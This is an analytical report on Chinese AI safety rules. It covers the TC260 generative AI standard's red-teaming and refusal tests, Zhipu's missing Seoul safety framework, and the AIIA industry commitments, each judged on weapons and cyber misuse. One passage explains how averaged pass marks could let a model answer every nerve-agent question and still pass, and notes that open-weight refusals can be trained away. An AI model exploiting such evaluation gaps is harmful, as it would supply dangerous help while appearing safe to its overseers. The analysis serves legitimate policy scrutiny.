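1. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers. They must cover all 31 risks in the standard's first appendix and every language and medium the service supports. The developer updates the bank at least once a month.
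2. Staff draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and check the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with keyword lists or classifiers.
3. At least 90% of the answers in each check must contain none of the 31 risks.
4. A separate bank of at least 500 questions covers things the model should refuse. Staff sample at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse 95% or more.
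5. Another bank of at least 500 covers questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300.

The last step keeps developers from passing with a model that refuses everything. The procedure also measures the model's output before any filtering, which safety researchers would like.

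The standard's legal force is not entirely clear. The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard. The list of risks and the size of the question banks are in its two appendices, both labeled "for Reference", although the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the document, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. Still, a developer that ignored the standard would presumably have difficulty at filing.

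### The 31 risks

None of the 31 risks in the State Administration for Market Regulation's list names CBRN weapons or help with a cyberattack. They fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property rights, unfair competition |
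| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

The closest entry is "promotion of terrorism or extremism", but it seems to cover propaganda rather than, for example, a laboratory protocol for making a toxin. Some other entries are broader, including harm to national security, harm to another person's health, and "other content prohibited by laws". A developer could put questions about nerve agents or malware under any of these, but the text doesn't require this. The minimum quotas for the individual risks total 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose the topics of the remaining 870.

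Even a developer that included weapons questions could learn little from the pass mark. If it filled one category with 50 of them, the minimum for a core-values risk, a random draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25. The model could give a dangerous answer to every one and still score 97.5% if it handled everything else properly. The refusal test could miss the problem too. If 20 of its 500 questions were about weapons, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the sample. An average is a reasonable way to judge insults or false information, where each extra bad answer does a little more harm, but a single useful answer about nerve agents may be enough to cause serious harm if the wrong person gets it.

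The test would measure refusals, not uplift, and people who download an open-weight model can train the refusals away. It is also unclear whether the standard covers publishing model weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through interfaces for users or programmers, "etc.", and a file on a download site isn't obviously either kind of interface.

The rules on training data have the same gap. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that mainly refers to 29 of the 31 risks. A database of papers on dangerous pathogens would probably pass. Seven months before the standard's publication, TC260 had recommended keeping weapons data out of training, but the standard does not include that recommendation.

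Timing may explain this, since the standard was already in draft in May 2024, four months before the first framework appeared. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that the May draft "didn't specify long term risks". The speaker thought the framework might indicate what would go into the final standards, but it did not do so for this one.

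The Georgetown translators mostly rendered *anquan* in the standard as "safety" because the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage". The standard requires developers to watch for malicious inputs, but its examples are attempts to hijack the model or steal its data. Like the cyberattack measure in the first framework, this requirement protects the model but does little to protect people an attacker might use it against.

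### The five tests

TC260's framework names weapons and cyberattack as dangers but doesn't require companies to test for them. Its standard sets out a detailed test with a pass mark, but that test covers other subjects.

| Test | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | Generative AI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | Yes. Both name nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and 1.0 also names cyberattack | No |
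| Sets a threshold | No. The five risk levels in 2.0 are general | No. The 90% pass mark covers other content |
| Requires testing against it | No. Developers choose what to test | No |
| Attaches a consequence | No | Not for these hazards, though a failed filing can stop a launch |
| Provides for publication or outside checking | No. Test reports need not cover weapons or cyberattack | Not for these hazards, though officials can examine the model |

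The framework's one discussion of weapons and cyber misuse is solid. In 2024, TC260 was already warning that AI could help non-experts with weapons, and its list of what AI could do for a hacker is more specific than the wording of some Western frameworks. It also advised registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. That advice might have become a threshold, but TC260 gave no figure and presented registration as a measure against all risks from use, rather than weapons in particular.

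The standard fails every test, even though it is the only one of these texts with practical force over developers. A service that does poorly in the filing process may never be released to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judge their own compliance. The Cyberspace Administration could use its power over filing to require a weapons evaluation, but the standard doesn't include one.

TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to the list of risks in its next revision. The standard would pass the first of the five tests, and developers would have to write at least 20 questions on each new risk. But the standard would still average the answers to those questions with answers about defamation and trade secrets, and a high score would show only that the model had learned to refuse.

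## What did Zhipu promise at Seoul, and has it delivered?

On 21 May 2024 Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments, promising to publish a frontier safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. No Chinese rule requires developers to write such a framework, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. It missed the deadline, though it claimed in two 2025 surveys to have published a framework. In a third survey, in 2026, it answered that it had not.

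### What the signatories promised

The UK government's text groups eight numbered promises under three outcomes. Five of the eight come under the first outcome, which is about managing severe risks:

1. Signatories assess the risks of a frontier model before they release it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.
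2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately mitigated it. They explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
3. They describe how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
4. They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguard can keep the risk below it, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
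5. They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, contains one promise, which is to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work. Under the third, transparency, signatories promise to publish information on how they are carrying out the other promises and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders take part in checking them.

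Each signatory publishes a safety framework to demonstrate that it has done these things. The signatories also affirm existing good practices, such as internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" and public reports on what their models can and cannot do.

The fourth promise is stricter than some signatories' current policies, including Anthropic's since it dropped its general promise to pause. The Seoul text allows for this by letting signatories change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons. The clause is much less help to a company that never published an approach.

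### Each company chooses its own severe risks

The Commitments do not mention CBRN weapons or using AI to attack computer networks. The word "cybersecurity" appears only in a promise to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

Each signatory therefore decides which severe risks to cover. The promise about thresholds limits that choice a little, because the company has to give specific examples of intolerable situations. Its thresholds should also align with international agreements that its home government has joined. China is a party to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so it would be awkward for a Chinese signatory to omit the risks from these weapons. But the text doesn't forbid omitting them, and Cohere's framework apparently does so.

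The definition of "frontier AI" creates a bigger loophole. The promises apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, that would cover just a few companies at any one time, and a developer six months behind the leaders could argue that it did not have to produce a framework.

Zhipu did not use this excuse in its survey answers. It would be a poor one, since it would also excuse several other signatories. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, took Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seriously enough to assess its capabilities, security and safeguards and compare it with past frontier models from the US and China.

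The transparency promise also works differently for a Chinese company. Signatories can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home government. Zhipu could therefore report its most worrying test results to the Chinese government, publish very little about them, and still keep its promise. It would still have to publish its framework, because the signatories specifically promised to do so.

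### Why Zhipu signed alone

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached other Chinese developers before the summit, and he cautions that their absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. He does not name these companies or explain why only Zhipu agreed.

Zhipu was not an obvious choice to represent the whole industry. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, according to CAISI. Singer ranks it third by market share among companies selling language models to Chinese businesses.

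Later events give some support to Singer's caution. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed the AIIA Commitments, which he believes the Seoul text directly inspired, so they were evidently willing to make some safety promises. However, Singer also notes that the Chinese pledge, unlike the Seoul Commitments, is not fundamentally about red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company must not let its models reach. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. If so, the same worry could have kept companies from signing the Seoul Commitments.

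Another possibility is that they preferred to start with a Chinese version. Singer says China tends to launch its own initiative before joining a similar foreign one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. This explanation fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain why Zhipu didn't wait too.

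Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. According to MLex, MiniMax is backed by Alibaba and Tencent and makes multimodal models and character-based chatbots, while 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. The larger Chinese developers did not join, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as non-signatories.

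MiniMax and 01.AI missed the deadline, but it would be unfair to make much of that, because the Paris summit began three days after the update. In January, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign at Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but by December neither had published anything that METR counted as a framework.

### Did Zhipu publish a framework?

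The records conflict, mostly because some repeat Zhipu's claims and others depend on whether someone found the document. The table lists them in order.

| Date | Where the record comes from | Zhipu's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Between February and April 2025 | METR's list | Not published |
| July 2025 | Zhipu's answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025) | Published, implementation in progress |
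| November 2025 | Indicator sheet by the Future of Life Institute | Published, implementation in progress |
| December 2025 | Zhipu's answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) | Published, implementation in progress |
| December 2025 | Grading sheets in the same index | None publicly found |
| December 2025 | METR's list | Not published |
| July 2026 | Zhipu's answer in the 2026 index | Not published |

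The three entries that record a published framework all seem to come from Zhipu. In the Future of Life Institute's multiple-choice survey in July 2025, Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress" over "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and it gave the same answer in the next survey. The institute's November sheet has almost exactly the same wording, so it seems to repeat Zhipu's answer rather than report a separate finding.

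The December grading sheets summarise each company's thresholds and safeguards, which required access to the framework itself. For Zhipu, they repeatedly list "No safety framework publicly found". The Future of Life Institute nevertheless printed Zhipu's claim in an appendix to the same report, apparently without noticing the conflict. It also advised Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", which implies that one exists.

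In the 2026 survey, Zhipu changed its answer to "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", an option it had also been offered before. The "(yet)" is part of the standard wording, so it isn't evidence that a framework is coming. The Future of Life Institute therefore recorded the framework as unpublished.

Most likely Zhipu had no published framework, and the 2025 answers were wrong. The last of the three answers is the most believable, because Zhipu had nothing to gain from it. The Future of Life Institute may have made a clerical error, as it did when it put an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column of the same appendix, but that would not explain why neither version of METR's list includes a framework from Zhipu. Zhipu might also have published a framework and withdrawn it, though neither organisation recorded seeing one.

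### What Zhipu may have in private

Zhipu may have counted internal rules as a framework. In all three surveys, it claimed to have a formal written policy of notifying a regulator if safety tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, defined in the question as a level of risk that bars deployment. A company can't follow such a policy without some idea of where the threshold is. OpenAI answered each time that it had no such policy.

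In July 2025 Zhipu also told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its latest model by training it to excel at dangerous tasks, including biological, chemical and cyber-offence tasks. This is close to what Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models. Zhipu also claimed to have round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks. The institute's survey gives biology and cyber as examples of such risks.

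If all of this is true, Zhipu has been doing a good part of the Seoul work without publishing it. But Zhipu only ticked boxes on a questionnaire, with no thresholds or test results attached, and some of its other answers seem inconsistent. In July 2025 it said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. Later that year it said it was still working on one, and in 2026 it again said it had one internally. It also reported a safety staff of 20 to 30 people across three teams in the 2025 index, but "10+" in a single safety centre in 2026. That change could reflect a reorganisation or a different employee filling in the form.

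Zhipu also listed its shares in Hong Kong between the last two surveys, on 8 January 2026. According to CAISI, this made it the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. A listed company has more reason to be careful about claiming to have published a document that investors can't find. This might explain the new answer, but Zhipu gave no explanation in the survey.

Zhipu does not appear to have published its own framework since then. The closest candidate is the 2026 framework for open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI, which covers misuse in some detail and is better evidence of serious interest than any survey answer. But that framework offers guidance to developers in general. To keep its Seoul promise, Zhipu would have to adopt that guidance or something like it as company policy, set thresholds for the GLM models, and state what it will do if a model crosses one.

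### Is missing the deadline a Chinese habit?

Several other companies were also late. The earlier copy of METR's list includes seven signatories without a framework, four of them not Chinese: Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft at that point and published a fuller version in August 2025.

The Chinese signatories now compare less favorably with the others than they did at the deadline. By December 2025, Nvidia had published a framework, and METR's list of companies without one had shrunk to six. The table covers all 20 companies that had signed by then.

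| | Chinese signatories | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 0 | 12 |
| Published something narrower | 0 | 2 (IBM and Samsung) |
| Published nothing | 3 (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) | 3 (Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute) |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

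The four companies that joined on 7 February 2025 are easy to compare because they had the same amount of time. By December, both American companies had a framework and neither Chinese company did. But only three signatories are Chinese, which is very few to generalise from. Eight of the 20 companies had no full framework, and if nationality made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of all three Chinese companies being among them.

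Other explanations have little to do with Zhipu being Chinese. Many of the published frameworks come from companies with far more money, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Several American developers also face legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Zhipu has taken no public position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on severe risks.

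Neither explanation fits every company. Magic and Cohere are small, yet both published something, while Mistral signed the EU code and still had no framework in June 2026. Mistral is also the best reason not to treat Zhipu's failure as peculiarly Chinese, because Mistral made the same promise on the same day and the 2026 index describes the status of the two companies' frameworks in identical words.

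### The five tests

The Seoul promise is much stronger on thresholds and the consequences of crossing them than TC260's guidance is. But it names no specific hazards, so it covers weapons and cyberattacks only if the signatory decides to include them.

| Test | The Seoul promise | What Zhipu has published |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | No. Signatories choose which severe risks to cover | Nothing |
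| Sets a threshold | No, but signatories promise to set their own | Nothing, though it claims to have an unacceptable-risk level |
| Requires testing against it | Yes for the risks a signatory chooses, but the method is open | Nothing, though it claims to have run biological, chemical and cyber tests |
| Attaches a consequence | Yes for the same risks. Signatories do not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risk below the threshold | Nothing, though it claims that it would notify a regulator |
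| Provides for publication or outside checking | Partly. Signatories publish a framework, but they can withhold sensitive details and decide how far to involve outsiders | Nothing |

A signatory that kept every promise would pass the first four tests, and probably the fifth, if it had chosen to cover weapons and cyberattack risks, but it could fail all five if it had chosen to cover neither.

Zhipu, like Mistral, fails all five on delivery because there is no document to assess. Its private policy of notifying a regulator might count toward outside checking if it covers weapons and cyber tests, but the survey answers don't make clear whether it does. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had not commissioned any outside organisation to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, even though external red-teaming is one of the good practices it endorsed at Seoul.

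MiniMax and 01.AI also fail all five, based on evidence up to December 2025. The Future of Life Institute leaves both companies out of its index, so neither has had to answer even a tick-box question for it.

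## What did 17 Chinese companies promise in December 2024, and what changed in 2025?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including all three that signed the Seoul Commitments, joined the AIIA Commitments, which CAICT drafted and released through the AI Industry Alliance. None of the pledge's six parts mentions CBRN weapons or the use of AI to attack computer networks. A revision in July 2025 added a promise to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios" but gave no examples.

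### The six commitments

Under the China AI Industry Alliance's text, companies promise to do the following:

1. Choose a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. They also take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models.
2. Have red-teaming experts test models before releasing or updating them. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
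3. Protect training data from poisoning, encrypt operational data, and control who can see business secrets and users' information.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them with simulated break-ins, and prepare for security incidents.
5. Disclose their safety practices, and tell the public what a model can do, what its limits are and what risks it might pose.
6. Research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

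The pledge covers more than the Seoul Commitments in two respects. It applies to any AI model, so a developer six months behind the leaders isn't exempt, and it explicitly requires tests before updates as well as new releases.

### Who signed

| Type of company | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Internet and finance | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine), Tencent |
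| Newer model developers | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecoms and hardware | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Huawei |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |

English readers can easily miss some of these companies because the translation in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything".

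Moonshot is the most notable company that did not sign. Singer describes it as an Alibaba-sponsored start-up that, like DeepSeek, had released an open-source reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o1. Alibaba's signature presumably does not bind Moonshot. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories but doesn't name the five additions, so Moonshot may have joined later.

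### What the commitments leave out

Each company sets its own risk baselines, and the pledge doesn't specify which risks to include, so a company could choose whether to cover biological weapons. The Chinese wording, at least in the 2025 version, is looser than the English. It refers to baselines that suit "actual needs" instead of "realistic" baselines, and a company could take "actual needs" to mean the needs of its business.

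The testing commitment gives a better idea of what the drafters had in mind. It lists five fields in which companies sell AI products and wrong answers cause trouble. Testing a medical chatbot should catch a dangerous dosage, but it probably won't show whether the same model could help somebody grow a pathogen. The list isn't exhaustive, so a company may also test for weapons risks, but it doesn't have to.

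The data commitment includes a promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models". The Chinese text of the revision shows that this means models must not leak business secrets, private information or files that users have uploaded. It is not a broad promise to block harmful answers. The infrastructure commitment is also narrow, because it commits companies only to testing their own defences. The people who do this will know how to break into computer networks, so they could also test whether a model makes their work easier, but the pledge doesn't require it.

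The Chinese commitments could have named these dangers briefly. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) did so in a single clause, in which American companies promised red-teaming for misuse and national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The Chinese drafters could also have borrowed from TC260, which had published its warning about weapons and non-experts three months earlier. They may have preferred general language to make signing easier. Another possible reason is bureaucratic, since TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration and CAICT belongs to the industry ministry.

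### Clause by clause against Seoul

| Subject | AIIA Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model, with extra priorities for large ones | General-purpose models at the frontier |
| Responsibility | A leader and a specialist team | Assigned roles and enough resources |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and specific examples |
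| Response at the limit | Processes for reducing risk, with no required outcome | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, during training; red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Security | Data, hardware and software | Unreleased model weights |
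| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate promise |
| Disclosure | Safety practices, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | A safety framework, along with capabilities and limitations |
| Outside involvement | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | An explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders take part |

The most important difference is that the Seoul Commitments include a promise to hold back dangerous models, while the Chinese pledge never requires a company to hold back any model. The UK government highlighted the Seoul promise when it announced the Commitments, but CAICT's one-sentence summary of them leaves it out and describes a promise to complete specified tests before release.

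The Chinese pledge does better on open-source models because it at least includes a promise about them. But the word "appropriate" in that promise could mean anything from removing dangerous training data to adding a warning on the download page. The vague wording is harder to excuse because CAICT itself acknowledges that simple back-end safeguards don't work well once a model is open.

### What changed in July 2025

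CAICT launched the 2025 Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) reprints CAICT's announcement and the framework's full text in Chinese and English. The first five commitments are almost the same as in December 2024. The seventh is new and covers international cooperation, public education and narrowing the gap in access to AI.

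The sixth commitment changed the most. Companies now promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent its potential abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This is the only promise about misuse in either version. It replaced an earlier promise to research bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, so the revision addresses loss of control less than the original did.

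"High-risk scenarios" could refer to weapons or to industrial uses, and CAICT's January 2026 report gives some support to each reading. It uses the same Chinese word for high-risk, *gaowei*, when it describes tests for hidden capabilities in "chemistry, biology and other high-risk fields". But where it uses the commitment's exact phrase, *gaowei changjing*, its examples are underground coal mining and the real-time control of power grids. A company could therefore keep the promise by preventing misuse of its mining software, without addressing weapons.

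The phrase "frontier fields" also doesn't make clear whether the new clause refers to catastrophic misuse. In the 2024 version, the examples of frontier applications were agents and robots, not biology. Zhang and colleagues call the new clause a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which seems about right.

A month before the conference, the Carnegie Endowment described it as an early test of whether "concrete commitments" on frontier safety would follow the creation of CnAISDA. By that standard, the revision was disappointing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped launch the revision, published its own framework with thresholds for severe risks in the same month, so the organisers had an example of something more concrete.

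The audience may help explain the weak wording. In the English version, self-discipline is critical to winning the trust of "the international community", but the Chinese sentence refers only to the trust of society. According to CAICT's announcement, foreign colleagues at the conference highly appreciated leading Chinese companies' progress on voluntary commitments.

### Was the revision left unsigned?

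Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other key stakeholders were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". The wording makes it sound as though DeepSeek signed in 2024 and then declined to sign again.

The opposing view is that there was no second round. It holds that the revision was the alliance's plan for follow-up work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

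The published text fits neither account very well. It calls itself a code of conduct and mostly repeats promises companies had already made, which would be odd for a work plan. But it has no list of company signatories. The 2024 text made its promises in the companies' name, while the 2025 text names the members of CnAISDA, which are mostly research institutions. In its announcement, CAICT treats the "signatory companies" as an existing group that it will work with through disclosure and testing.

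CAICT's January 2026 report also gives a signature count only for the 2024 pledge, and describes the revision as led and published by CAICT. Most likely, nobody asked the companies to sign the revision, at least not publicly. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. For the same reason, the new promise about misuse may not bind any company.

### What the signatories disclosed

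In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the 2024 pledge. The alliance's disclosure website has 43 "typical practices" across the six commitments, according to CAICT's report. They include descriptions of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

This was a real step beyond signing, because most of the companies apparently disclosed their safety measures within eight months of promising to. Zhipu, by contrast, still had no published framework two years after Seoul. The number of companies also suggests that the pledge was growing. There were only 17 original signatories, so if only signatories took part, at least one of the five newcomers must have joined by then.

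CAICT counted only 43 practices from the 18 companies, fewer than three per company. One practice from each company for each of the six commitments would have made 108. CAICT may have counted only the best examples. Its report does not list the companies or describe any weapons or cyberattack test among the practices.

Such a test is most likely to appear in the disclosed risk baselines. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT gives examples of what signatories treat as safety work. Alibaba's main compliance points are personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. iFlytek checks its training platform and other systems for security flaws, and Tencent has a tool that scans AI infrastructure for vulnerabilities. These precautions are useful, but they protect the companies and their customers rather than the people a malicious customer might attack.

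The July disclosures also predate any work on the revised promise about misuse, and CAICT's report describes no later round. The report doesn't say that anyone has checked the disclosures. It recommends future testing, partly to ensure that companies' disclosures are true.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at China's Tsinghua University, argues that an open pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance, "however sincere it may be". He wants third parties to run repeatable tests before a model's release, including tests of its ability to write attack code and spread dangerous knowledge. Dong doesn't discuss the AIIA Commitments, but his proposal would fill their main gap, which is that self-reported practices can't show an outsider whether a model is dangerous.

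### Singer's case for convergence

Singer sees the 2024 pledge as part of "a surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers that frontier AI needs safeguards. He points to similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and to some identical language. He hopes such voluntary pledges could become the basis for informal international rules while the two governments struggle to agree.

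Singer attributes the absence of red lines mainly to economic priorities, including Beijing's wish to avoid appearing to repeat its COVID-era crackdown on technology companies. The text fits this explanation, since it presents "high-level" safety as support for "high-quality development" and its testing priorities are commercial. Economic priorities are a weaker explanation for the missing hazards, because listing biological weapons among the things to test for would hardly have slowed growth.

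Rivalry with the United States is another possible explanation. Dong complains that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy, because they help justify export controls and protect certain companies. If Chinese officials felt the same way in 2024, they may not have wanted to copy the thresholds. But Dong was writing in August 2026, after Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model, so his article is weak evidence of what anyone thought two years earlier.

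The Chinese commitment and the Seoul pledge have similar headings and include some of the same procedures, but the Chinese commitment never mentions severe threats. Singer therefore overstates their similarity when he writes that both promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats", which is true only of Seoul. The difference matters for misuse because the Chinese companies have not agreed to look for the same dangers.

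### Colville's reply

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, thinks Singer has mistaken shared vocabulary for shared beliefs. In his view, the companies' idea of safety is closer to the one in China's generative AI standard, which puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. Regulators had been working on the standard since at least February 2024, so the signatories would have known about it when they promised to test their models. Ten of the 17 also had input into it.

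As evidence, Colville cites sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process helped create. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and instead praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted government initiatives.

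This is good evidence that Chinese developers train their models to follow political rules, but it doesn't show that they neglect weapons risks. A company can censor answers about Uyghurs and still test whether its models help with nerve agents. Colville himself notes that companies have internal safety tests.

The pledge's text doesn't support a purely political reading. It doesn't mention socialist values, separatism or prohibited content, and none of its five testing fields is political. If the companies had only meant to repeat their legal duties, they would have had little reason to discuss robots, open-source releases or public reports on a model's limits.

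Colville's argument is most convincing as a prediction of how companies will handle a vague promise. They already have to test their models against the standard before launch, so a company that has also promised unspecified red-teaming can save money by counting those tests toward both. CAICT's report suggests that the alliance thinks similarly. It describes the alliance's own safety benchmark as addressing content safety and helping companies stay within compliance limits. Its examples of tests for whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability are all Western: METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

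CAICT knows about the Western approach, though its knowledge seems a little out of date. It describes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as having four risk levels and treating radiological and nuclear threats as a main area of risk, but that version has two levels and sets no threshold for those threats. Still, CAICT presents OpenAI as an example of how a developer should decide which frontier risks to accept, which makes it harder to argue that Chinese institutions care only about political safety.

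Singer is right that the companies borrowed the form of the Seoul Commitments, and Colville is right that similar wording doesn't prove similar testing. On weapons and cyberattacks, the pledge is too vague to support either of them. It mostly covers reliable products, secure data and good management, which would suit a company whether or not it shared the Party's priorities.

### Who leads whom?

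It is hard to know whose views the pledge represents, because a ministry's think tank drafted the promises, runs the alliance's secretariat and collects the disclosures, even though the term *self-discipline* suggests that companies are regulating themselves. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of an earlier pledge with a commentary, calls the alliance a "pseudo-official organization". By 2019 the alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its council's vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360.

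That earlier document was a draft Joint Pledge on AI industry self-discipline, which the alliance released for comment in May 2019. Members would promise to keep AI fair, explainable and under human control, and to avoid creating new dangers "through the abuse of artificial intelligence". The draft is even more general than the later commitments, but it mentions misuse, which is absent from the 2024 pledge and returned in 2025.

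Singer argues that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, the AIIA Commitments might also become law. The draft Joint Pledge mentions neither subject, so it provides little direct support for Singer's argument. Singer also credits recommendations from the alliance's working groups, which may have had more influence than the pledge. Alternatively, officials may already have been planning to regulate and used the alliance to prepare companies for the new rules.

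Something similar seems to be happening again. CAICT has started work on an industry standard for managing AI risks that covers organisation, procedures and risk control, which are also the subjects of the first AIIA commitment. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile aren't simply waiting for instructions, as CAICT thanks them for helping with the report that describes this project.

The signatories' part in the generative AI standard also suggests that influence runs in both directions. The ten that contributed could have asked for questions about weapons or cyberattacks, and so could two scientists who, according to Colville, had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The final standard contains no such questions. They may have asked for them and been turned down, or they may never have asked.

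If the pledge leads to regulation, officials will probably start with its commitments. That could usefully require many more companies to have safety teams, red-teaming and incident plans. But the pledge contains no weapons threshold, so officials would have to take one from another source if they wanted one.

### The five tests

| Test | AIIA Commitments, December 2024 | 2025 Commitments Framework |
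|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | No | No. "High-risk scenarios" has no definition |
| Sets a threshold | No. Companies choose their own baselines and the risks they apply to | No. The wording is unchanged |
| Requires testing against it | No. Red-teaming is compulsory, but the dangers are optional | No. The wording is unchanged |
| Attaches a consequence | No | No |
| Provides for publication or outside checking | No. Disclosures need not cover weapons or cyberattack | No, though CAICT plans to test how companies carry out the commitments |

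Both versions fail all five tests. They are weaker than Seoul on thresholds and consequences, and weaker than TC260's framework on naming the hazards.

A company could fill all of these gaps in its own baselines. Without contradicting the pledge, it could set a limit on help with biological weapons, test for it, publish the results and withhold any model that exceeded the limit. Zhipu's private "unacceptable-risk" threshold may be such a baseline. But a company can also claim to have kept all six commitments without ever asking its model a question about weapons.

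## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework limit misuse?

The Shanghai Framework covers most of what the companies' pledges leave out. It sets limits for biological, chemical and cyber risks and specifies when developers should restrict or suspend a release. But Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it as guidance, and no commercial developer appears to have adopted it as company policy.

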